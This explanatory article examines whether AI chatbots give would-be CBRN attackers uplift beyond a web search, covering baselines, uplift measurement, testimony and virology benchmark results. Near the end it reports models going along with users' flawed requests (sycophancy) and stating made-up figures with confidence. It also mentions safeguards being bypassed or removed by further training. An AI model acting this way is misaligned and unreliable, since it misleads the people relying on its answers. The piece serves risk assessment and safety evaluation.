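# AI and CBRN weapons: why help beyond a web search to non-state actors is the threshold concern

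## The argument and the terms it uses

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the past few years, companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have tested whether their models could help someone make one, and lawmakers have taken up the same question. Much of this work rests on the argument that a model adds little danger by repeating facts anyone can find online, but becomes dangerous when it can guide a person through the whole task. According to this argument, such help matters most for people without government support. The best-known statements of the argument come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

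A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxicity of a substance. A biological weapon spreads a microbe or virus that causes disease, or a toxin that a living organism produces. If the disease is contagious, it can spread far from the site of the attack. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon explodes by releasing energy from atomic nuclei, and it needs rare materials that governments guard closely. Most of the evidence about AI and these weapons concerns biology. When Amodei first put the case to the US Senate, he reported research only on biology and said he suspected similar misuse might be possible with chemical and nuclear technology.

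### Attackers, help and thresholds

A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs with its own staff, facilities and budget. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's resources or direction, such as a lone attacker, a cult or a terrorist group. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004), which told all states to give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to outlaw such attempts, uses a slightly different definition: a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition is based on authority, whereas the argument about AI is based on resources. People who act without a state's authority usually lack its resources too. One exception is Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who, as Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks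 of 2001. No state authorised those attacks, but Ivins already had the kind of training that the argument assumes a non-state actor lacks.

Skill also varies. A novice has at most basic scientific training and no relevant laboratory experience, while an expert has advanced training in the relevant science, usually a doctorate. Many people fall in between, and the companies worry about them in particular. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is concerned with people who have "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. An engineer who has never worked in a biology laboratory is a novice at laboratory work, but has more technical training than the average member of the public.

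Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with what the same person could achieve without it. The baseline fixes what "without it" means: the resources the person is assumed to have anyway, usually the internet without AI tools. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a typical measurement in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat, with help from the internet, from its GPT-4o model, or from a research version of GPT-4o that would not refuse. The internet group shows the baseline. Since nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, the experimenters compare groups of people and read the uplift from the difference:

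uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success at the baseline

People also state uplift as a ratio, which means little without the baseline it multiplies. In his essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January, Amodei wrote that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling would raise a chance of one in a thousand to three in a thousand, and a chance of one in four to three in four.

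Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the baseline risk. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company's public rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, limited its commitments to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". To get from uplift to marginal risk, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one would do.

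Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and either find hard to write down or usually don't write down. Anthropic includes both manual and visual skills that are hard to describe and received wisdom that is left out of written protocols. A model that learns from text is more likely to pick up the received wisdom, since someone may have written it down somewhere. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Semafor, for *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), that tacit knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile. She doubted that an AI model could replicate such knowledge.

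A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy pairs each threshold with the stronger safeguards required once a model reaches it. The company can therefore agree on what it will do before anyone knows when that will happen.

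### Three premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little risk.
2. Serious risk begins when a model joins the information into a working whole, so that a person can get from one end of the task to the other.
3. States already have this ability, and most non-state actors do not.

Therefore the thing to watch for is help to non-state actors beyond what the web gives them.

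Amodei made this argument in an autumn 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said the models of the day did sometimes provide information beyond what a search engine offers, but "not in a way that can be stitched together". States could already do many of these destructive things to a high level, he said, but non-state actors could not. Anthropic would move to its next level of safeguards when models became helpful enough to change that. He also set a higher level for models that could improve the work of a state that already knew what it was doing.

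Amodei concedes that a model can beat Google on a number of separate questions and still fall short of the danger he has in mind, because the answers do not combine into a usable whole. Help that covers every stage of a task and fits the stages together is called end-to-end assistance. Amodei later compared it to technical support that guides an inexperienced user through each failure until the thing works, though here the process might take weeks or months.

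The premise about states covers only "most" non-state actors because groups with some money and some trained members can make partial progress toward these weapons without AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, obtained the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. There is therefore no sharp line between those who stand to gain from a model and those who don't.

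The three premises do not cover motive, which Amodei addresses separately. He argues that people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers and much to lose, while people who want to kill at random tend to lack the skill and discipline, and that this mismatch has protected everyone else. A model that gives the skill to anyone who asks would remove that protection. He also takes seriously an objection he says he has rarely seen raised, that bad actors may not use useful help even if it exists. The process takes months, which requires patience that many disturbed people lack, and a biological weapon may well infect its maker. Amodei answers that the motive only has to appear once, and that ideologically driven terrorists have shown plenty of patience. His reply justifies taking precautions, and the three-premise argument identifies an ability for developers to look out for, but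 neither provides a probability of attack.

The main elements of the argument were in print before Amodei took them to Congress. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes an exercise in which OpenAI had outside specialists put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 cut several hours from the research without a loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged that the information would be most useful to individuals and non-state actors without formal scientific training. It also considered access to GPT-4 insufficient on its own, because information is only one "ingredient" of a weapon and the necessary materials and equipment are often hard to get. GPT-4 was weakest at long, multi-step instructions, the kind of help the argument treats as dangerous, and its answers there were more likely to be vague or wrong. The exercise did not try to estimate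 how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to help make a weapon.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

The argument reached a wide political audience on 25 July 2023, when Amodei appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He pointed out that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March.

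In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei divided the risks of AI into short, medium and long term, and asked senators to focus most on the medium term, which he put at two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether language models could contribute to the misuse of biology. He wrote that some steps in such misuse involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and require a high level of specialised expertise. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that, without appropriate guardrails, they would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, giving many more people the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

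Outsiders could check little of the evidence for this. Amodei described the findings at what he called "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, which is understandable given the subject. Semafor reported that November that Anthropic had hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours probing Claude for harmful biological information, and that Anthropic would not comment further on the results. Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, did say the models were a lot more capable in science than he had expected.

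During the hearing, the forecast also changed from a conditional risk with a range of dates to something much closer to a deadline. Amodei included the condition about guardrails in the written version but left it out of the spoken one, which Hendrix (2023) published a few days later in *Transcript*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, opened the session by telling the witnesses that a number of them had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less. *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Reuters, 2023) reported worry in both parties, and by November Vice President Kamala Harris was warning of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in a speech. Semafor's reporter wrote at the time that there was not yet enough evidence that language models increased the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared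 with a search engine.

The two to three years Amodei gave in July 2023 ended by July 2026. The lack of a known AI-assisted biological attack would not by itself prove him wrong, since he predicted what models would be able to do without guardrails, and developers have since added them. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds. OpenAI also took a precaution that year when it decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). In January 2026 Amodei thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a STEM degree outside biology through the whole process, which is a little short of his earlier prediction that they could fill in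 all the missing pieces.

### A conditional and a claim about the present

The first premise of the argument is that if a model only repeats what a search engine finds, it adds little risk. This follows almost directly from the definition of marginal risk, so no new model can refute it. People who object that it is all on Google anyway tend to confuse this premise with the factual claim that current models do only repeat what a search engine finds. Whether that claim is true depends on the model and the date. If a new model does more than repeat what a search engine finds, the premise is still true but doesn't apply to that model.

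The claim that models offered nothing beyond a web search was already doubtful in 2023. When Anthropic announced its policy that September, it placed its current models at a level where information on bioweapons was not yet useful, either because it was too unreliable or because a search engine could also provide it. But Amodei had told the Senate two months earlier that models could fill in some steps missing from Google. The reassurance therefore depended at least partly on the models' unreliability, which developers were working hard to reduce. Looking back, Amodei maintains that Google never had all the necessary information and that by the end of 2023 models were clearly going beyond it on some steps.

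Even the conditional needs careful reading, because "only repeats" can mean that a model gives the same information for the same effort, in a form the person can use equally well, or merely that the facts exist somewhere online. The premise is safe under the first meaning but much weaker under the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the relevant information is already accessible on the internet, but that models let novices find it and put it in context faster than they could by searching alone. A model that repeats only public facts may therefore still help a novice more than a search engine would. Someone who would have given up after two weeks of contradictory web pages might keep going if a model gave clear answers in an afternoon. How much weaker the premise is under the second meaning depends on what an ordinary web search gives a person who does not already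 know the field.

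## What a web search already provides, and how the comparison is made

To judge how much danger a chatbot adds, an analyst has to know what the same person could have done without it. In one of the first studies of biological misuse, Soice and colleagues (2023) had three small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. They concluded that language models would make the agents of pandemics widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the study had no baseline, since nobody tried the same exercise with only the internet. Without one, the results don't show whether the students would have got just as far with a search engine. Later trials added an internet-only group.

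### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

An attacker who has a language model doesn't give up the web, so both terms of the uplift formula usually include it: P(success with model and web) − P(success with web), where P stands for probability. The same two probabilities also give the ratio:

ratio = P(success with model and web) ÷ P(success with web)

Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.25% on a very hard task, and from 20% to 50% on an easier one. The chance is multiplied by 2.5 in both cases, but it rises by 0.15 percentage points on the hard task and 30 on the easier one. If a thousand people attempted each task, the model would add one or two successes on the hard task and 300 on the easier one.

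Marginal risk depends on the difference between the success rate with a model and the rate with only a web search. Even a small difference may matter a great deal, because one extra success in a thousand attempts would be a disaster if it caused a pandemic. The ratio of the two rates is specific to one task and doesn't carry over well to others. If half the people with only the web already succeed, a model can at most double their chances. On a task where almost everyone fails, a model could multiply the chance of success by ten and most people would still fail.

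Small differences are also very hard to detect. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 40 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 50%, but about 12,000 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. The largest trial that Peppin and colleagues review had 100 participants. Experimenters partly get around this by scoring written plans, because smaller groups are enough to detect a difference in scores. They then have to work out how much a better plan would improve the chance of a successful attack, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this link. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement in the plans than against a small but important change in the risk.

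### What physicists could learn from open literature

Long before chatbots, an American weapons laboratory tested how much people could do with public information. By 1960 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about an unspecified "Nth country" that might be next. In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory assigned two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Both had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

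The laboratory expected the Nth Country Experiment to take one year, but it took about three. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, reports that the physicists finished a design that the laboratory considered credible. After their last briefing, James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

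The public literature of the 1960s therefore held enough for some people to design a nuclear weapon. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the use of the laboratory's library and computers. The experiment shows how much public information helped experts with time and institutional support, and a novice at home would have gained much less from it.

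The Nth Country Experiment also produced only a design. To build the weapon, a real Nth country would still have needed nuclear material, factories and several hundred staff. Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could do it, but only if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

The laboratory allowed the physicists in the experiment to communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. Frank explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could have given secrets away. This bears directly on the argument about AI, because an expert's reaction to a half-finished idea was valuable information that the physicists couldn't get from a library.

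The US Department of Energy still withholds the list of public works that the physicists consulted, even though every item on it was unclassified at the time. Officials evidently believe that knowing which public documents matter is itself worth protecting. The physicists had spent three years learning this, among other things.

### The Justice Department's survey of 1997

After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, Congress ordered a study of how much public material taught people to make bombs and weapons of mass destruction, and how far terrorists had used it. The US Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject in the Library of Congress, and the titles of more than 110 texts on a single website. It concluded that anyone interested in making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction could "easily obtain detailed instructions".

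For weapons of mass destruction, this conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Most of the material the officials listed was about conventional explosives. They wrote that the publications on nuclear devices only "purport" to explain how to make one, and they called their own survey "cursory". Congress had asked them six questions, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), but had not asked whether the instructions worked. Some evidently did not. The officials quoted an internet user who complained that he had followed a posted recipe and nearly lost his arms.

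The survey shows that instructions were easy to get in 1997, but not how many of them were any good. Nor does it show that public information is harmless. Investigators had repeatedly found published manuals in the possession of people who planned or carried out attacks, and the Department took this as circumstantial evidence that criminals had relied on them. Law enforcement agencies expected published instructions to keep playing "a significant role".

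In 1999 Congress made it a crime to teach someone how to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the information for a federal crime of violence. The maximum sentence is 20 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the offence covers both secret information and information available in a public library. Some recent AI laws, however, make an exception for public information.

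### The case that public information adds no risk

The most careful version of this case comes from the debate over open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Once the weights are out, the developer can't recall them or see what people do with them. Several researchers had warned that terrorists might use open models to make biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that such warnings mean little until someone shows what the models add to closed models and to older technology such as web search. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

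1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much risk of this kind exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist already, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add, in view of the existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
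6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia doesn't count as an added risk at the fourth step, because the same risk exists without it. Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study identified a threat but did not establish the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the incomplete studies can't show on their own that open models make society less safe, but they don't claim the studies were wrong. They also admit that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with threats nobody has thought of yet.

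Peppin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in general and concluded that the models of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They quote the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government advisory body, which had reached the same view in January 2024. The Commission reasoned that language models "do not provide new information" beyond what the internet offers.

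Both groups of researchers add that information may not be the main obstacle. Faster access to it won't help a person who has read everything and still fails in the laboratory. On this view, a model that refuses to discuss public facts inconveniences students and researchers but only makes an attacker do one more search.

This is a strong argument about the burden of proof. In early 2024 people were making confident claims about AI and pandemics based on studies like that of Soice and colleagues, and it was reasonable to ask for a comparison. But without a comparison the size of the risk is unknown, which does not mean the risk is small. The conclusions about evidence also apply only to the time they were made. The Commission's statement began "At this time", and both the Commission and Peppin and colleagues were judging models that are now more than two years old.

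### Public does not mean found, understood or trusted

The Commission argues that because models provide no new information, they add no significant risk. This relies on the weaker reading of "no new information", which requires only that the facts exist somewhere online. But a person still has to find the right material, understand it and know which parts to believe.

Kapoor and colleagues accept this point for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop has long allowed people to make such images, but they find that open image models still add considerable marginal risk, partly because people without any skill can use them much more easily. If ease of use can add risk there, the fact that something was already possible can't settle whether chatbots add risk in biology. Experimenters have to measure whether a chatbot makes biology easier in the same way.

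The first difficulty is finding the material, since a beginner may not know the words to search for. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, contrasts typing a question and getting a complete, synthesised answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

Information that is easy to find can still be hard to understand. The journalist who interviewed Götting, who has a doctorate in neuroscience herself, looked up a protein she half remembered from her textbooks in the public database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. She found the page immediately and for free, but struggled to follow its codes and scores. She writes that a chatbot could explain the terms, but that she would still have needed far more expertise to do anything with them. Her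 experience gives some support to both sides.

A web search also leaves users to judge which instructions to trust. The internet user who nearly lost his arms found a recipe and understood it well enough to try it, but couldn't tell that following it was dangerous. Wrong instructions protect the public to some degree, because a would-be attacker wastes time on them or gives up. A model that could reliably separate good sources from bad ones would weaken this protection without revealing anything secret. An unreliable model might strengthen it, since a novice can check a chatbot's answer no better than a web page and may be more inclined to believe it.

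### The "already public" defence after the Las Vegas explosion

OpenAI used the defence in January 2025, after an attack with conventional explosives rather than CBRN weapons. The case still shows how much the defence leaves out. On New Year's Day Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas moments before the vehicle exploded. The blast injured seven other people. Six days later the police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to Fortune (2025), his searches covered explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

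OpenAI told the Las Vegas Review-Journal in an emailed statement that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned the user against harmful or illegal activities. The statement appears in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database.

TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* notes that officials did not disclose what ChatGPT had told Livelsberger, so the public can't check the first claim. Even if the claim is true, it only shows where else the facts were available. To measure uplift, an investigator would have to know whether Livelsberger would have found the same facts with a search engine, how much longer that would have taken, and whether he would have gone ahead without them.

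ChatGPT may well have given Livelsberger no uplift. A search engine can tell anyone whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, and as a member of the Army's special forces he probably knew more about explosives than most people who might ask a chatbot. A later article in Fortune (2025) accepted that he could have got the information by other means, but argued that ChatGPT makes information easier to get. The local sheriff thought it was the first time anyone in the United States had used ChatGPT to help build a device of this kind. His claim was about how Livelsberger used the chatbot and OpenAI's was about where the information could be found, so they could both be right and we still wouldn't know whether the chatbot made a difference.

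### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

So far "the web" has meant web pages and a search engine that finds them, but most people now also see AI-written text when they search. Google puts summaries by its Gemini model alongside search results, so people may be using a language model without having chosen to. If the control group in a trial has these summaries, both groups are using AI, and the measured uplift is likely to shrink. The non-profit Active Site avoided this problem in a recent laboratory trial by giving its control group the internet without AI. That makes the comparison cleaner, but fewer and fewer people use the internet that way.

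The baseline can also include other companies' models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models. It treats the added risk as minimal if the new model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

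Closed models complicate the comparison because their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. The baseline should include the help an attacker could actually get from a closed model, which may be much less than the model is able to give, though it may also be more than the developer intends. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, since people sometimes find ways around the safeguards.

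The internet without AI is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. For a company deciding whether to release one more model, it makes sense to include existing models in the baseline. If an equally capable model is free to download, the company protects nobody by holding back its own. However, this second baseline rises with every release.

Suppose a person with only the web has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task, and each of five successive models multiplies the previous chance by 1.3.

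| Release | Chance of success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the web alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web alone | 2.0% | – | – |
| First | 2.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Second | 3.4% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Third | 4.4% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| Fourth | 5.7% | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Fifth | 7.4% | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |

Each of the five releases raises the chance of success by only 30% over the one before, but together they multiply the original chance by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A rule that required stronger safeguards once a model doubled the chance of success would take effect at the third release if the baseline were fixed, but never if the baseline were reset with each release. The five models could come from five different companies, each of which could truthfully say that it had added little to what was already available.

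The drift is also hard to reverse with open-weight models. If a company withdraws a closed model, the help available to an attacker may fall again, but copies of an open model stay in circulation and can become more dangerous after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's open-weight model that works through problems step by step. Its better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards, and people can weaken those safeguards by training their own copies further. A comparison that was accurate at release may therefore understate the model's help to an attacker a few months later, so the framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

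A fixed baseline attributes to each new model everything that earlier models already made possible, so after enough years every new model will look dangerous, even one that adds nothing. It also becomes harder to recreate as AI spreads through the software that people use to look things up. But only a fixed baseline shows how much the risk has risen in total. OpenAI uses one in its safety policy, comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT.

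## What a language model can add to a search engine

People who believe that a language model adds something to a search engine may mean that it supplies information missing from the web, or that it assembles information already there into something a person can use. Amodei discussed missing information in his Senate testimony and assembly in his later remark about stitching answers together.

### Missing pieces and assembly

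To show that a model supplies a missing piece, a tester needs a question with a known answer, a model that gets it right, and competent people who can't find the answer online in a reasonable time. Nobody can prove that a fact appears nowhere on the web, so a failed search by people who know the field is about the best evidence available. A few good examples are enough, and the test doesn't require novice participants.

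Assembly is harder to show because the tester has to watch people attempt a whole task, some with a model and some with only the web, and check whether the parts of each result work together. A high score on separate questions isn't enough, because someone can have a hundred correct answers about baking and still not know which to act on first, or not notice that two of them assume different ovens.

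A language model may give answers that a web search wouldn't, partly because its training text goes beyond what most searchers would ever read. Anthropic mentions scientific papers, books and online discussions. A model may also work out an answer by combining parts of it from many pages, even if no single page contains the whole. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people call some knowledge "tacit" only because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, a model can supply some of this knowledge by connecting the pieces, while a searcher could read every relevant page and still miss it.

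### The kinds of help

In its September 2025 account of biological risk, Anthropic expects people who once looked for weapons information in pamphlets, and later on the internet, to ask AI models instead. It argues that this matters because a static website can't help someone in real time when they get stuck in a complex and unfamiliar process, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could act as an assistant.

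A language model can explain why sources disagree, while a search engine only ranks them. Suppose a first-time gardener wants to grow tomatoes on a balcony and finds a dozen pages that disagree about how often to water them. A model can explain that some of the advice is for greenhouses and some for open ground, and that one page was written to sell an irrigation kit. Recent models seem to do this well with scientific material too. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and were impressed by how it brought conflicting research together. All three had doctorates, though, so they were in a good position to check its answers.

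The gardener may also need help with specialist language. The seed packet describes the variety as "indeterminate", meaning the plant keeps growing instead of stopping at a certain height. A search engine can explain that almost as easily, so a model adds little for any one word, but it adds more when every second sentence contains an unfamiliar term and the reader would otherwise give up.

General guidance then has to fit the gardener's situation. Gardening websites are written for everyone, but this gardener has a small pot and a north-facing balcony in Scotland. A model can take this into account and suggest lettuce. People on a web forum could do the same, but they may take a day to reply and may ask why someone wants to know. That question matters much more to a person with something to hide than to a gardener. Conversations with a chatbot aren't necessarily private either, since companies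 such as Anthropic monitor their platforms for misuse. However, nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a person's own computer.

Sometimes the most useful help is a question the user didn't know to ask. A gardener may ask which pots to buy for a balcony, and a good adviser will ask how much weight the balcony can bear, because wet soil is heavy. Search engines suggest related questions, but mostly based on what other people have searched for rather than on the user's own plan. A model can raise the question of weight if the user has described the plan, but it may not do so unprompted, and a beginner may not think to ask what they have forgotten. Transformer describes models as able to solve specific problems "for people who know what to ask for", which leaves out many beginners.

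Finally, a model can diagnose a failure from a description. If the gardener's tomatoes develop dark, sunken patches at the bottom, a model can identify blossom end rot and suggest watering more regularly. A search engine also does well here, because thousands of gardeners have written about the same problem. The model's advantage increases when the problem is rare, or when there are several symptoms and no page matches them all. The gardener can also come back a week later, report what happened and get another suggestion.

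Sorting, explaining and fitting are all forms of assembly. Diagnosis is the kind of help most likely to supply something missing from the web, because experienced people often solve such problems without writing down how. Biosecurity researchers have also focused much of their testing on it.

### Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) gives more detail about Gryphon's tests for Anthropic. Casagrande wrote it for a December 2023 forum on the gravest risks of AI, to which Senator Chuck Schumer had invited him. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge, covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They put each question to the models at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented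 answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

"At least sometimes" is a weak standard. A model with a one in ten chance of answering correctly has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A virologist who reads all ten answers can probably pick out the correct one, but a beginner sees only ten answers that disagree. The result is therefore better evidence of what an expert could have got from 2023 models than of what a novice could.

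Casagrande also reported that a colleague, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. The models could also help experienced scientists with stages of the work outside their training. Casagrande expected users to get better at asking models which questions to ask.

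He cautioned that the questions didn't show whether the knowledge would be enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. Nobody had yet made a large enough comparison to find out. Gryphon had good evidence that the models contained many pieces of this knowledge, but much less evidence that the web lacked them or that a person could combine them.

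Gryphon then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later models might already be able to truly help an attacker.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2023 the leading models had near-perfect scores on two of the most common tests of biological knowledge, according to Transformer. Such scores are weak evidence of uplift if the answers are in textbooks, because a search engine could find them too. In spring 2025 researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, introduced a test meant to avoid this problem. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes the test as "Google-proof", meaning its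 questions require practical know-how that a web search can't easily find.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, which virologists with doctorates wrote and checked. Many concern experiments that have gone wrong, and some depend on images. The test focuses on methods that could serve either medicine or misuse, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. About three dozen experts with internet access answered questions in their own specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in each expert's speciality.

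Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next flagship model. Anthropic ran the test itself for the Claude Mythos 5 system card, its June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks.

| Who took the test | Score | Source |
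|---|---|---|
| Human experts, in their own fields | 22.1% | Center for AI Safety |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 47% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 56% | Anthropic |

Differences in how each organisation ran the test may explain gaps of a few points between models, but the gap between the models and the experts is much too large for that. Virologists who could search the web scored 22% on these questions, and the models did about twice as well or better. This is good evidence that models can supply information that experts don't find through a web search, at least in laboratory troubleshooting.

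The test questions were chosen because they are hard to answer with a search engine, so the scores don't show how much a model helps with an ordinary laboratory question, which a search might answer. The marking also makes the gap between the models and the experts look wider. In SecureBio's multiple-choice tests, a model has to select all the correct answers to a question. Suppose that each question lists five statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *p*⁵. Someone who is right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, and someone who is right about 89% of them would score 56%. On these assumptions, the experts know a good deal more than their score suggests, and the models' lead is substantial but smaller than it looks.

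### What a question-and-answer score leaves out

A virologist who writes a test question describes the experiment, includes the relevant details and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them in words. A gardener who writes "my tomatoes look bad" will get a much less useful answer than one who mentions dark patches and missed waterings.

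The score also does not show whether a person could carry out the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that such tests do not measure hands-on skill or whether novices can get expert-level help from a model during a long, complex task. Most earlier biology tests gave a model a single query, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes, whereas a real user's conversation may last hours or weeks.

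Even on the VCT, people using models can score much lower than the models do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a study from the AI company Scale AI in which biology novices who used models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices beat the experts' average but scored only about half as high as the models. They must sometimes have failed to get the right answer from the model, or got it and chosen another. Scale AI concludes that the risk depends heavily on how well people can work with a model, as well as on the model's capability.

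### Where the help breaks down

A model can be wrong without sounding unsure. Chemists who probed an early version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards for Anthropic found that it presented figures with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell which figures were reliable was to recalculate them. A trained chemist can do that, but a person who needed the model for the calculation usually can't. SecureBio and RAND researchers who read the conversations from a recent laboratory trial found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

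Models also tend to go along with a user's mistakes, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Outside specialists tested Mythos 5 with requests that contained deliberate scientific flaws. The model often detected the flaw but carried out the request anyway, instead of advising the user to reconsider. In the gardener's case, a model would write a detailed plan for growing tomatoes in deep shade and mention partway through that tomatoes need sun.

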